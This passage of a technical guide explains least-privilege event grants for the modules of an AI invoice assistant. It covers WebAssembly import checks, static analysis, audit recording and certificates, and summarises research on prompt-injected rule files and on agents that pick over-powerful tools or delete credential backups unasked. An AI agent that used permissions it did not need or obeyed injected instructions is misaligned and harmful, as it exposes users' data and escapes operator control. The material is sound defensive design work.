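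A prefix may also match unrelated names. In a 2017 discussion on GitHub, a Kubernetes user asked for permissions that match names by pattern. Another participant, liggitt, replied that access to a deployment called "my" would then include one called "my-app". Ending the prefix with a separator, as in "ledger.", prevents accidental matches but still lets in names added later. It is safer to have the host replace the pattern with the exact names it matches at the time and show them to the reviewer, so that the grant contains only those names.

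Exact names don't protect against changes in what an event kind allows. If the developers give MailSend a new argument for attaching files from the host's disk, every module granted MailSend can send out those files, although no grant has changed. The developers should instead leave MailSend as it was and create a new kind for mail with attachments.

The host also needs a rule for names it does not recognise. *matrix-sdk 0.18.0*, a code library for the chat network Matrix, ignores them, so a misspelt entry grants nothing. A warning to the reviewer would also help, because otherwise the first sign of the mistake is a module that does not work.

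A list can also be too long. Bühler and colleagues repeated their experiment with Android's entire permission list in place of their own. The language models then gave a few servers permissions such as reading text messages, which a manual check showed to be mistakes. The servers could reach a phone only by sending it commands from the computer, so the right entry was system.exec. The longer list gave the models more names that sounded right but were wrong. But merging entries to shorten a list can give a module more access than it needs. Bühler and colleagues merged precise and approximate location into one entry, so a weather tool that needs only the name of the town may also learn the street.

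A reasonable rule is to split a kind when some module should have one part of it without the other. For example, MailSend could become StaffMailSend and OutsideMailSend, which adds one entry to the list. Granting Notifier only StaffMailSend then keeps its messages inside the company, provided the host checks addresses against the staff directory. A separate kind for each of 200 employees would add 199 entries, and someone would have to edit the list whenever a person joined or left. A scope is better for distinctions with many or changing values.

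### Permission to receive events

The grants so far cover only what a module may emit. Three of the assistant's event kinds carry information between modules, so the grants also need to specify which modules may receive them. If the host let any module subscribe to any event, Notifier, which lacks MailRead, could still get the text of every email Inbox collects by subscribing to TextReady. It could then use its MailSend grant to forward that text to an outsider.

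To prevent this, each module needs a second list, which names the event kinds it may receive. Extractor's list contains TextReady, Bookkeeper's contains InvoiceFound, Notifier's contains PaymentNoted, and Inbox's is empty. These lists allow three of the twelve possible combinations of a module and an internal event kind. Replies need no entries. For example, when Inbox emits MailRead, the host returns the messages only to Inbox.

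Receive lists also help a reviewer see which modules a hostile document can reach. If a new module needs nothing from suppliers, leaving TextReady, InvoiceFound and PaymentNoted off its receive list keeps invoice text away from it.

Tauri, a framework for building desktop applications from web pages, has separate permissions for emitting events and listening for them. The default set in Tauri's *core permissions* includes both, so a developer who accepts it gives a page both abilities without having to consider whether the page needs them.

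The Matrix library makes finer distinctions. It controls widgets, small web applications that run inside a chat program, with one list of event types a widget may read and another of those it may send. The sample grant in the library's test code has four entries for reading and three for sending. It lets the widget read the events that record who is in a chat room but not send them, so the widget cannot change the membership. The widget may also read everyone's entries for who has joined a call but send an entry only for one specified user, so it could show who is on the call but not add or remove anyone else.

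## Working out which kinds each module needs

Once the list of event kinds is finished, someone has to decide which kinds each module gets. A module needs a kind if part of its intended work fails without it. The code is not a reliable guide, because it may emit events that the intended work doesn't require. For example, an Extractor that mails its author a copy of every invoice emits MailSend, but it doesn't need MailSend to read invoices.

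If N is the set of kinds a module needs and G is its grant, the over-grant is the fraction of the granted kinds that the module doesn't need:

over-grant = |G ∖ N| / |G|

Here G ∖ N is the set of kinds in G but not in N, and the bars mean "the number of". Bookkeeper needs LedgerRead, LedgerPost and PaymentNoted. If the company also gives it MailSend, one of its four kinds is unneeded, so its over-grant is 1/4.

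The over-grant figure is less useful when the kinds are broad. If the catch-all kind Call replaced the six outside effects, Bookkeeper's grant would be Call and PaymentNoted. It needs both, so its over-grant would be zero, even though it could send mail. A reviewer should count missing kinds separately, because a grant of only LedgerRead has an over-grant of zero but leaves Bookkeeper unable to post anything.

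### Asking the author

The easiest method is to have the module's author list the event kinds it needs in a manifest. Authors tend to ask for too many, because an extra kind has no downside for them and may save a second request when the module gets a new feature.

*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt et al., 2011) compared the permissions that Android apps requested with those their calls to the system required. Many apps requested more than they needed, sometimes because the documentation was unclear, so even careful developers made the mistake.

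Authors also forget to declare some of what their code does. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, gives the example of a script that fetches a web page, saves it in a cache folder and reads it back to summarise it. The manifest covered using the network and reading the cache, but not writing to it. Metere found the omission by analysing the script's code.

### Analysing the code

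Static analysis works out what a program could do without running it. Metere's version, a form of abstract interpretation, replaces the program's actual values with summaries, such as "any address under example.com". It builds up a set of effects, each consisting of a capability (roughly an event kind) and a summary of the arguments. The main rules are:

- A call to a known system function adds the effect that a table lists for it. For example, Python's requests.get adds network access.
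- Where the program can take either of two branches, the analysis keeps the effects of both.
- For a loop, the analysis repeats its calculation until the set stops growing. It makes the summaries coarser if necessary, so that this happens soon.
- If the program can run text as code, through functions such as eval or exec, the analysis assumes that it can have every effect.
- If it starts another program, the analysis assumes the same of that program, unless it has analysed that one too.

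Here is a short version of Bookkeeper to which the rules can be applied by hand:

```
when InvoiceFound(invoice) arrives:
    matches = LedgerRead(invoice.number)
    if matches is empty:
        LedgerPost(invoice)
        if invoice is unpaid:
            PaymentNoted(invoice.amount, invoice.due_date)
    if DEBUG is on:
        MailSend("developer@example.com", invoice)
```

The second line puts LedgerRead in the set. The analysis cannot determine whether an invoice will be a duplicate or already paid, so it adds LedgerPost and PaymentNoted. It also adds MailSend because DEBUG might be on. If the company never switches DEBUG on, the module never sends mail, and a grant copied from the analysis has an over-grant of 25 per cent.

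The overestimate is deliberate. An analysis is sound if it never leaves out an effect that the program can have, so it also includes some that never happen. The overestimate can be large. If the author replaced the calls with a general emit(kind, data) and read the kind from a settings file, the analysis would have to report all nine kinds. Bookkeeper needs three, so the over-grant would be 6/9, or 67 per cent. An Extractor that emits whatever event its language model specifies has the same problem, and Metere notes that no analysis of program code can usefully predict a model's output.

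Metere proves that the method is sound, provided the table and rules cover everything in the language that can have an effect. Metere's published tool searches the code for text patterns instead of performing the full analysis, so it could miss a call written in a form that no pattern covers. More thorough analysers can replace it. Metere also allows a manifest to declare more than the code can do, because the proof is meant to show that no effect falls outside the manifest, not that the code can produce every effect declared in it.

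### Recording what the module does

Another method is to run the module and note which kinds it emits. *Permissions*, a page in the manual for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, describes an audit mode for this purpose. With the option `--permission-audit`, Node.js checks each operation against the permissions but doesn't block anything. When a check fails, it publishes a message with the name of the missing permission and the file or host concerned. A developer can grant some permissions in advance and log only the rest.

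A host for event grants can offer the same mode by checking each event against a draft grant, logging any failure and delivering the event anyway. It should also log the sender. Node.js applies its permissions to a whole process, so if all four of the assistant's modules ran in one process, the Node.js log would not show which permissions Bookkeeper needed and which Notifier needed.

Recording can miss things the module does rarely. Suppose suppliers collect most payments by direct debit, and only one invoice in 200 leads Bookkeeper to emit PaymentNoted. The chance that 100 invoices contain no such case is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the company has to record about 600 invoices. These figures assume the cases are spread evenly. If a module does something only when the accounts close in December, a recording made in June will miss it, however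 many invoices it covers.

A recording can also include events the module doesn't need. If a hostile invoice tricks a module into sending mail during the trial, MailSend will appear in the log just like an event the module needs. The mail will also go out, because audit mode logs events without blocking them. The Node.js documentation describes its permissions as a "seat belt" for trusted code and warns that malicious code can bypass them even when they are enforced. The company should therefore use a sandbox, with a copy of the mailbox and a dummy ledger, to record a module from an unknown author.

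### Asking a language model

A language model can propose a grant from a description of the job, before any code exists. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) tests this with AuthBench, a set of 120 tasks for agents that type commands in a terminal. For each task, a model is given the instruction and the environment and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. Human reviewers checked the reference permissions. Programs test whether the task still works under the model's policy and whether attacks succeed.

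The models often left out permissions that a step of the task required, and also granted access that the task did not use or that exposed sensitive files. Telling a model to be stricter or more generous would reduce one error and increase the other. More reasoning time did not help, and only made each model more consistent in whichever error it tended to make.

Splitting the work into two steps did help. The model first simulates the task and lists everything it seems to need, then questions each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8 per cent for models that tended to grant too little, and it made attacks less successful for every model tested.

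### Combining the results

The table shows what the four methods might produce for the version of Bookkeeper above. The answers are invented, but each has the error typical of its method.

| Method | Proposed grant | Over-grant | Needed kinds missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's declaration | LedgerRead, LedgerPost, PaymentNoted, MailSend, HttpGet | 2/5 | none |
| Static analysis | LedgerRead, LedgerPost, PaymentNoted, MailSend | 1/4 | none |
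| Recording of 100 invoices | LedgerRead, LedgerPost | 0 | PaymentNoted |
| Language model | LedgerRead, PaymentNoted, MailSend | 1/3 | LedgerPost |

Static analysis and recording are most useful together because they err in opposite directions. A recording shows only kinds of event that the module's code can emit but may miss some, while a sound analysis includes all of them and possibly others. The full set of kinds the code can emit therefore includes every recorded kind and no kind that the analysis excludes.

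Of the kinds in the table, the reviewer can drop HttpGet immediately, because the analysis shows that the code cannot emit it. LedgerRead and LedgerPost appear in both sets, so the reviewer only has to ask whether they belong to the module's job. PaymentNoted and MailSend appear in the analysis but not in the recording, so the reviewer reads the lines that emit them. The reviewer keeps PaymentNoted and asks the author to delete the debugging line that emits MailSend. A second analysis then gives exactly the three kinds that Bookkeeper needs.

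A more direct check is to take a permission away and see whether the work still gets done. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the rule files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. An attacker can hide instructions in such a file. In the paper's example, the developer asks the agent to rename a function, and the rule file tells it to upload an archive to another machine before finishing. The upload requires permission to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the other machine.

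Aletheia runs the task four times from the same starting files, once with all three permissions and once with each permission removed in turn. If the full run and a restricted run both pass the project's tests, the task didn't need the missing permission, and Aletheia flags the rule file as suspicious. The tests have to come from someone other than the rule file's author, who could otherwise write tests that pass only if the upload happens.

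Aletheia detected all 314 malicious rule files in the evaluation and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones. It took an average of 44 seconds and cost 22 US cents per file. For event grants, the method depends on the tests as much as recording depends on the sample. If no test covers an unpaid invoice, PaymentNoted will look unnecessary.

### When there is no single smallest grant

Testing the removal of each kind separately can mislead when two kinds do the same job. For example, suppose the host also offered SupplierRead, which returns a supplier's invoices and bank details, and Bookkeeper could look for duplicates with either SupplierRead or LedgerRead. Bookkeeper would still work if only one were removed, so separate tests would mark both as unnecessary, but it would fail if both were removed. Shi and colleagues test each removal separately because they are looking for suspicious requests.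 Someone who wants a working grant should leave a kind out permanently once the tests pass without it, and then test the next.

This always ends with a grant from which no event kind can be removed, but the order of the tests determines which grant that is. Bookkeeper might end up with LedgerRead, LedgerPost and PaymentNoted, or with SupplierRead in place of LedgerRead. Both grants have an over-grant of zero. LedgerRead may reveal salaries and SupplierRead reveals bank details, so neither grant is clearly more restrictive than the other.

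If every event has exactly one kind, a finished module has only one smallest grant, which consists of the kinds of the events it emits. The choice comes earlier, when someone decides how the module will do its job. In systems where several permissions cover the same operation, even finished code can have more than one smallest grant.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) measured how often this happens in two published tables that show which operations each permission allows. One covers Microsoft Graph, through which programs reach mail, files and user accounts in Microsoft's services. The other covers 517 Google interfaces.

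Xu's method treats a task as a set of operations. A grant is sufficient if its permissions together allow all of those operations. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only some of the operations it allows. Xu generated tasks by grouping related operations, such as all operations on one type of resource, and used a program to list every minimal grant for each task.

Between 29.8 and 33.3 per cent of the Microsoft Graph tasks had more than one minimal grant, depending on how the program signs in. The highest figure is based on only 24 tasks, and the others on 493 and 450. For Google, the share was 3.2 per cent of 2,822 tasks. Xu attributes this to Google's more finely divided permissions. The tasks come from the tables, not from records of real agents, so the percentages describe the two permission systems rather than how often an agent will meet the problem.

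The alternatives can differ greatly in reach. To list and create certain access grants in Microsoft Graph, a program can use a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that each accept particular requests) or one that reaches 11. The second permission includes at least one endpoint that the first lacks, so it is not just a smaller version of the first. Microsoft rates both at level 4, the top of its privilege scale. In the two sign-in modes with enough data, 67.4 and 74.4 per cent of pairs in which neither permission contained the other had equal ratings. So did about 61 per cent of the pairs in which one permission was a smaller version of the other, so the scale is a coarse guide in general.

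Counting operations doesn't settle the matter either, as two of Xu's examples show:

| Task | Minimal grant | Operations allowed | Of these, operations that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read project information in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse | bigquery | 286 | 144 |
| | cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 61 |
| Manage application registrations in Microsoft Graph | Application.ReadWrite.All | 243 | 153 |
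| | AppRegistration.Create and Directory.Read.All | 297 | 20 |

In each case, the grant that reaches less can change more. Xu compared pairs of minimal grants by how many operations they allow, how many of those operations change something, how many services they reach, and whether they include administrative functions. At least two of these measures gave conflicting results for 28.7 per cent of the Google pairs and for 15.7 and 23.4 per cent of the pairs in the two main Microsoft modes.

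Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. The reviewer should see what the module could read and change under each one, then choose based on which harm matters most. If a leak would be worse than a false entry, the grant that lets the module read less is better, even if it lets the module change more. The reviewer should write down the reason, since someone with different priorities might later think the choice was a mistake.

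The host's developers may be able to avoid the choice. If two grants both suffice, a new permission limited to the operations they share would also suffice and would be smaller than either. For Bookkeeper, the developers could add a DuplicateCheck kind that takes an invoice number and returns only yes or no. Bookkeeper would then not need LedgerRead or SupplierRead, and would not see salaries or bank details.

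Language models can help with the comparison, but they shouldn't make the final choice. Xu gave six frontier models lists that mixed minimal grants with larger ones and asked for the grant with the least additional authority. The models picked a minimal grant in 99.0 per cent of 1,708 decisions. Choosing from these lists is much easier than writing a policy from scratch, which AuthBench requires, because every option was sufficient. Even so, in 22.1 per cent of the decisions, another option was at least as good as the model's choice on all four measures and better on at least one.

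### Whether agents use rights they don't need

Unneeded permissions are a risk partly because software may use them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes four coding agents that were asked to tidy up a folder containing two files of rubbish, two project files and an old backup of login credentials. The agents had permission to delete anything in the folder, and three of the four deleted the backup, although nobody had attacked them.

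*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on eleven language models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario has a task that any of six tools can complete. Three of the tools are ordinary, and three have more power than the task requires. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel form or by writing directly to the database, which skips the usual checks. Two language models and then human reviewers confirmed that the ordinary tools were sufficient. During the test, the ordinary tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection.

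Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9 per cent, for the small model Qwen3-8B, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), tests on a separate benchmark called FORTIS showed substantial over-privilege among ten models, including the somewhat newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

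Errors made agents much more likely to choose powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Telling the agents which tools are powerful might help. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) by running the same scenarios on eight models. In one condition, they ended each tool's description with a label giving its type of access and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. In another, they instructed the agent to use the least privilege necessary and to retry a failed tool before moving to a stronger one. Other runs used both the label and the instructions, neither, or an irrelevant label giving the tool's response time.

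They also corrected a weakness in the original measure, which ignores a powerful tool if the agent has already tried each ordinary tool once. Every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt, so the agent still had no need for the powerful one. The table gives results for the five larger models, as percentages of scenarios:

| Model | Powerful tool used before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool used at any point | Task completed without one | Completed without one, given labels and instruction |
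|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 62.9 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 16.0 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

Kimi K2.5 looks fairly careful in the first column but used a powerful tool in most scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it usually stopped after three errors and reported that it had failed, so it completed few tasks.

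Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. With labels, the share of scenarios in which Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool too early fell by 19.3 percentage points, but the share in which it used one after trying every ordinary tool once rose by 15.1 points. With both labels and the instruction, seven of the eight models completed more tasks without a powerful tool. The irrelevant label did not reduce early use for any model, so the information about privilege seems to have made the difference.

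The exact rates deserve some caution, because the tools are simulated and the results vary between laboratories. Yang and colleagues report a rate of 55.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, while Parkinson and colleagues report 12.9 per cent. But both found that errors led most of the models to use more power than they needed.

A recording from a week without errors can therefore make an extra kind look more harmless than it is. If Bookkeeper contained a language model and had MailSend in its grant, it might send no mail for months. If the ledger then went offline, the model might email the invoices to someone who could enter them by hand, perhaps at an address it found in an invoice. Without MailSend, it could only retry or report the error. Labels and instructions are still worth adding for the powerful kinds a module needs, since the grant cannot stop the module from using those at the wrong moment.

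## Checking grants before modules are linked

Once the company has settled Extractor's grant, the host still has to check that the file it loads can emit only ModelCall and InvoiceFound. The best time to check is just before linking, because none of the module's code has run yet and it has no connection to the host's functions.

### The procedure

The host needs the module's binary (the compiled file), its manifest and its grant. It also needs kind_of, a table in which the host's developers have recorded the event kind for every function they offer to modules. Some of these functions are helpers with no effect outside the module, such as one that copies an incoming event into the module's memory.

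```
check_and_link(binary, manifest, grant):
    used = empty set
    for each import in the binary's import list:
        if kind_of has no entry for import:
            refuse: "unknown import"
        if kind_of[import] is not "helper":
            add kind_of[import] to used
    if used has a kind that the manifest lacks:
        refuse: "undeclared"
    if used has a kind that the grant lacks:
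        refuse: "not granted"
    record hash(binary), grant, version of kind_of
    link the binary to the functions it imports, and no others
```

The host links a module only if the manifest declares, and the grant allows, every event kind that the binary's imports give access to. In set notation, this condition is U ⊆ D ∩ G, where U is the set of kinds the imports give access to, D is the set the manifest declares and G is the grant. A module's author cannot bypass this check by giving an import a harmless name, because the host uses its own table to match each name to a function. If an imported name is not in the table, the host refuses the module.

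Only the comparison with the grant protects the company. The comparison with the manifest shows whether the author has described the code correctly, and it can never let in a kind that the grant excludes. A host can therefore manage without a manifest, and it will often have to. Sahu (2026), in *Packaged, But Not Portable*, surveyed 68,072 plugin bundles for coding agents. The open standard for these bundles, published in July 2026, has a manifest that gives the plugin's name, version, author and licence but not what the plugin does. About 32 per cent of the bundles listed their skills or tool servers in the manifest anyway, but under the standard the loading program is meant to ignore such fields. Many bundles also contain several manifests, one for each agent product. The copies disagreed in 95.6 per cent of the 3,998 such bundles that Sahu checked. A host that relies on a manifest should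 therefore choose one copy and record its hash too.

The host ties its approval to the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, because names don't identify code reliably. In Sahu's survey, 300 repository owners offered something called code-reviewer. The host should also link the same copy of the file that it checked, because someone could swap the file on disk between the check and a second read.

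### An Extractor that also imports MailSend

Suppose the agent that wrote Extractor delivers a new build. It has added a feature that emails the developer whenever the language model's reply makes no sense, but it has not changed the manifest. The host reads four imports:

| Import | Event kind | In the manifest | In the grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_input | none (helper) | not needed | not needed | accept |
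| model_call | ModelCall | yes | yes | accept |
| invoice_found | InvoiceFound | yes | yes | accept |
| mail_send | MailSend | no | no | refuse |

U is {ModelCall, InvoiceFound, MailSend}, which is not a subset of the grant, so the host refuses the whole build. The host has to refuse it before linking because a WebAssembly module can run code as soon as the host links it.

The host refuses the build even though, as with Bookkeeper's debugging line, it might never have sent any mail. The agent might have removed the feature and left the import behind. If the author adds MailSend to the manifest and tries again, the reason for refusal changes from "undeclared" to "not granted", and a person has to decide whether to grant it. It is probably best to keep MailSend out of Extractor and define a new event kind, ExtractionFailed, which Notifier may receive. The staff would still hear about bad replies,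 but the module that reads strangers' text would not be able to send mail.

### Leaving a function out or returning an error

Hosts differ in how they handle functions a module has not been granted. According to Docs.rs' *Module capability*, a WebAssembly plugin for the uni-plugin framework declares its capabilities in a manifest, and the loader grants some of them. The framework adds a host function to the linker only if the plugin has the matching capability. Some grants also contain patterns, such as the folders a plugin may read, which the framework compares with the arguments of each call at run time.

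grain, a program for running agents, links the function but makes it refuse. Its host functions cover logging, environment variables and web requests. As Docs.rs' *Crate grain_plugin_wasm* explains, a plugin that calls one without the matching capability gets an error back.

Returning an error is less strict than leaving out the import. WebAssembly code cannot start until the host has supplied every import, so a host that leaves out mail_send cannot run the new Extractor at all, even if the rest of it works. With grain's approach, the company could use the build straight away and lose only the error emails. The host could also log each refused call, so the company could see whether the module tries to send mail.

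Leaving the function out is safer because the module then has nothing to call. If the function is present, the protection depends on a test inside it, which the host's developers have to remember to include in every function they write. If they omit the test from one function, every module that imports that function can use it. A refused call can also have unwanted effects in a module that contains a language model, because the model may treat the refusal as a failure to work around. Yang and colleagues found in tests that agents used powerful tools much more often after ordinary ones had failed.

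For untrusted modules, the host should leave out ungranted functions and refuse any build that requires them. If a feature is optional, the author can supply a second build without it. For older modules that nobody can rebuild, a stand-in that always returns an error is reasonable, as long as it contains no code for the real effect, so that a mistake in it cannot, for example, send mail.

### Why WebAssembly suits the check

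The procedure relies on the import list being complete, which is not true in every runtime. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) describes a system that ran into this problem, a product for running multi-step AI tasks made by McCann's employer, Mashin. Each step belongs to a module that returns a list of events, which McCann calls directives. A trusted interpreter checks the events and carries them out, so the modules must have no effects of their own. An earlier version ran the modules on the BEAM, the virtual machine for Erlang and Elixir, and checked which other modules each one imported.

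That check stops accidents but not a hostile author, because a program can do things that its import list doesn't show. On the BEAM, a program can compute a function's name at runtime and call it without importing anything. It can also run text as code, load more code or start another program.

Searching the code for suspicious calls helps only partly. McCann argues this from Rice's theorem (1953), which covers properties of what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can give the right answer for every program. "Has no effects outside itself" is such a property, so any analyser must sometimes be wrong or fail to answer. To be safe, an analyser can reject every program it cannot show to have the property, as Metere's analysis does. McCann claims that on the BEAM this would reject most ordinary modules, because the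 language's everyday features are so dynamic. This is plausible, but McCann gives no measurements.

Rice's theorem applies to what a program does when it runs, so it does not limit the import check, which only reads the module's file. No algorithm can decide for every module whether it will ever call mail_send, but any host can look for mail_send in the import list.

In WebAssembly, a module's import list is complete because no instruction looks up a function by name, runs text as code, loads native code or starts a process. A module also cannot load other modules by itself. It can make indirect calls, in which it picks a function from a numbered table while running. McCann points out that the table can contain only the module's own functions, its imports and whatever the host puts there. The host's developers therefore have to keep ungranted functions out of the table, or the module could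 call them without importing them.

Large modules often contain parts by different people. WebAssembly's newer format, the component, lets an author join several parts into one file, and parts can contain further parts. *Write Once, Instrument Anywhere* (Gilbert, Miller and colleagues, 2026) presents Splicer, a tool that inserts monitoring code between such parts. To find where to insert it, Splicer determines from the binary alone which part supplies each import. Any import that no part supplies has to come from the host.

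The same analysis would help with a refused Extractor. If the build contained the author's code and a stranger's library for reading PDF files, the company could find out which one imports mail_send. The import may be a misunderstanding if it comes from an error-reporting feature in the author's own code, but a PDF library has no reason to send mail. Components import interfaces, which are groups of functions, so the host's developers should not put reading and sending mail in the same interface unless kind_of has an entry for each function. If the company inserts its own monitoring tool, the host has to check the result again, because it is a new binary with a new hash and perhaps new imports.

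### Signed certificates

McCann's newer system compiles modules to WebAssembly and compares their imports with a whitelist of permitted host functions. Some of these functions only handle data, for example by joining strings or reading the settings for the current step. Each of ten others builds one kind of event, such as an HTTP request or a file operation, and adds it to the module's output without carrying it out. WASI's functions for files and networks are not on the whitelist, so a module that imports them fails the check.

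The whitelist also includes a function that writes to a log, which McCann classes as having no effect. This classification is too lenient, because whoever reads the log receives whatever the module writes there. If the company sends its logs to an outside service, Extractor could use the function to leak the text of invoices. A log function should have its own event kind, or the host should keep the log as private as the invoices.

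When a module passes, a certifier issues a certificate. It contains a hash of the binary, a hash of the list of imports with their classifications, and a digital signature over both. Before the module runs, the host goes through six steps:

1. Verify the signature.
2. Compute the binary's hash and compare it with the certificate.
3. Do the same for the list of imports.
4. Read the imports from the binary again and compare them with the list.
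5. Look up each import in the current whitelist.
6. Confirm that the list's conclusion is "pure", meaning that every import is permitted.

Steps 4 and 5 repeat the essential check, so a company that checks modules on its own host gains little from the signature. A record of approved hashes works as well, provided nobody else can edit it. The certificate is more useful when someone elsewhere needs evidence, such as an auditor or a business partner whose program calls the company's. McCann warns that a thief with the certifier's key could get any binary past the host, but under the six steps a binary with a forbidden import would still fail at step 5. The theft would matter more to a partner who trusted the signature without examining the binary.

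McCann proves that a module which passes can have no effects except through its events. The proofs are on paper, not checked by computer, and they assume that five components work correctly. In the invoice assistant, this trusted base would be:

- the WebAssembly runtime, which must not let a module out of its sandbox
- the code of the functions that the host supplies
- the kind_of table, since every module could send mail unnoticed if it listed mail_send as a helper
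- the checking procedure, which must be the only way to start a module
- the part of the host that receives events and carries them out

McCann reports that Mashin previously had to trust about 37 modules with 17,000 lines of code, plus every module anyone might add. The new trusted base does not grow when someone adds a module, but it is not automatically sound. People at Mashin still check the host functions by reading their code.

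In McCann's own measurements on one Apple computer, the check took about a twentieth of a millisecond per module (39 to 42 microseconds in the abstract, 49 to 53 in the results tables). Running a module to get its list of events took 256 to 398 microseconds, or about 5.5 milliseconds if the system had to compile the module first. A call to a language model often takes most of a second, so speed is no reason to skip the check. A bigger obstacle is that modules must be written in a language that compiles to WebAssembly. Elixir does not, so Mashin's existing Elixir modules stay on the BEAM with the weaker check.

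### When one import covers every kind

An import list shows event kinds only if each kind has its own import. McCann's design meets this condition, with ten functions for ten kinds of event, but the module in McCann's worked example does not. It imports four functions, which get the length of the input, get the input, set the output and write to the log, and it writes its events into the output as data. The check still shows that the module cannot act by itself, but every module with these four imports looks the same, whether its events request a calculation or the deletion of a file. The interpreter has to distinguish these requests when the events arrive.

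Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in this direction in *Beyond Static Endpoints*. Normally an agent calls a web service one step at a time and consults its language model between steps. With their system, ToolPro, the agent writes a short program for the whole task, and a server compiles it to WebAssembly and runs it next to the service. This cut the average time on their most complex test, which involved two services, from 52.7 to 24.5 seconds.

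A ToolPro program reaches services through a single imported function, CALL, which takes an endpoint (the operation wanted), the data for it, and a label that marks the call as READ or WRITE. For the invoice assistant, U would be {Call} for every module, so the host could refuse all the modules or none. Call is again a catch-all kind, but in the import list instead of the grant. Before a program runs, the agent's side of ToolPro checks that it contains the endpoints its task needs, whereas a grant check must make sure that it contains no others.

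Liu and colleagues have a good reason to send everything through one function. If a program posts three invoices and then crashes, the server repairs the program and runs it again from the start. The function then returns the stored results of the three postings instead of posting the invoices again. To do this, the function needs a record of every WRITE call in order.

A host can show event kinds in the import list and still record every call. It can offer ledger_post, mail_send and the rest as separate imports, each of which passes its own fixed event kind to one shared recording function. Since ToolPro's server already rewrites and compiles each program, it could probably generate these imports automatically.

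If a generic import is unavoidable, the host must look up each event's kind in the grant at run time. This enforces the same limits, but the company learns of problems later. An Extractor that emails the developer only after a nonsensical reply might run for months before the host refuses anything. To find the problem earlier, a reviewer would need the source code, and perhaps a compiler that tracks event kinds in types.

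### Checking more than event kinds

Before running a module, a host might want to know more about it than its event grant. *FreeForm Harness* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues at Amap, part of Alibaba, 2026) describes an agent system for Android phones in which each plugin comes with a nine-part descriptor. Anyone may publish a plugin, and if none suits a user's request, a coding agent writes one. In the table below, a hook point is a place in the system's work where plugins can attach their own code.

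| Part | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| R | services the plugin requires |
| O | services it can use but does not require |
| P | services it provides to others |
| Hₒ | hook points it owns |
| H_b | hook points it only observes |
| H_w | hook points it wraps, so that it can cut the normal work short |
| E | prefixes of the events it may emit |
| C | the type of settings it accepts |
| α | when it starts: immediately, when needed, or on certain events |

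E is close to an event grant, although its prefixes have the same drawbacks as wildcards.

The system compares the descriptors of all installed plugins before any of their code runs. It rejects the set if two plugins own the same hook point or provide the same service. It also rejects a plugin that starts on an event that no plugin may emit. The invoice assistant's host could check its lists of permitted events in the same way. If Bookkeeper may receive InvoiceFound but no module may emit it, the ledger will stay empty, and the host can report the problem before the first invoice arrives.

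In Zhang and colleagues' tests on one phone, the system rejected all 14 malformed plugins and accepted four correct ones. It also refused six attempts by running plugins to go beyond their descriptors. The researchers then removed other mechanisms to find out whether they mattered:

- Without the code that reconnects and cleans up after a plugin changes, 17 of 20 trials left old connections or data behind.
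- Without a log that records each planned wake-up in advance, 12 mismatches appeared after 30 forced restarts.
- Without a central arbiter for shared resources such as the camera, control of the resources ended up split between plugins in 90 of 120 trials.

None of these tests removed the check on emitted events, so the evidence for that check is the six refusals, which show that it works against some straightforward attempts. Zhang and colleagues did not study hostile publishers, who would look for less obvious ways around the check, and they list this among the limits of their evaluation.

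The system also can't enforce the descriptor equally for all plugins. It can hold plugins that are only settings or sandboxed scripts to their descriptors, because they have to go through the system for everything. Plugins in native code, which the phone's processor runs directly, can act without going through the system, so it can't reliably hold them to E. It relies instead on the publisher's signature, a test run on disposable Android systems in the cloud, a trial period on the phone, and measures that stop a crash from spreading. A test run has the same weakness as a recording, since a malicious plugin can behave well until the test is over. Only one of the 27 plugins that the coding agent wrote in the main test was native, so few users' requests may need native code, but a hostile publisher could choose it deliberately.

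There is also a gap in the printed rules. A plugin has a general descriptor for its class and another for each installed instance, and the instance is supposed to be able only to narrow what the class allows. Zhang and colleagues write the rule for an instance dᵢ and a class d_c as:

dᵢ ≤ d_c ⟺ R(dᵢ) ⊆ R(d_c) ∧ O(dᵢ) ⊆ O(d_c) ∧ α(dᵢ) ⪰ α(d_c)

The rule covers the services an instance uses and when it starts, but not E, the event prefixes it declares. Suppose a class may emit only events that start with "invoice.", and an instance declares both "invoice." and "mail.". If R, O and α are the same for the class and the instance, the instance satisfies the rule even though it can now emit mail events. This may be only an omission from the formula, since Zhang and colleagues state elsewhere that declared prefixes limit what a plugin emits. Anyone who copies the rule should add E(dᵢ) ⊆ E(d_c) and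 similar conditions for the hook points.

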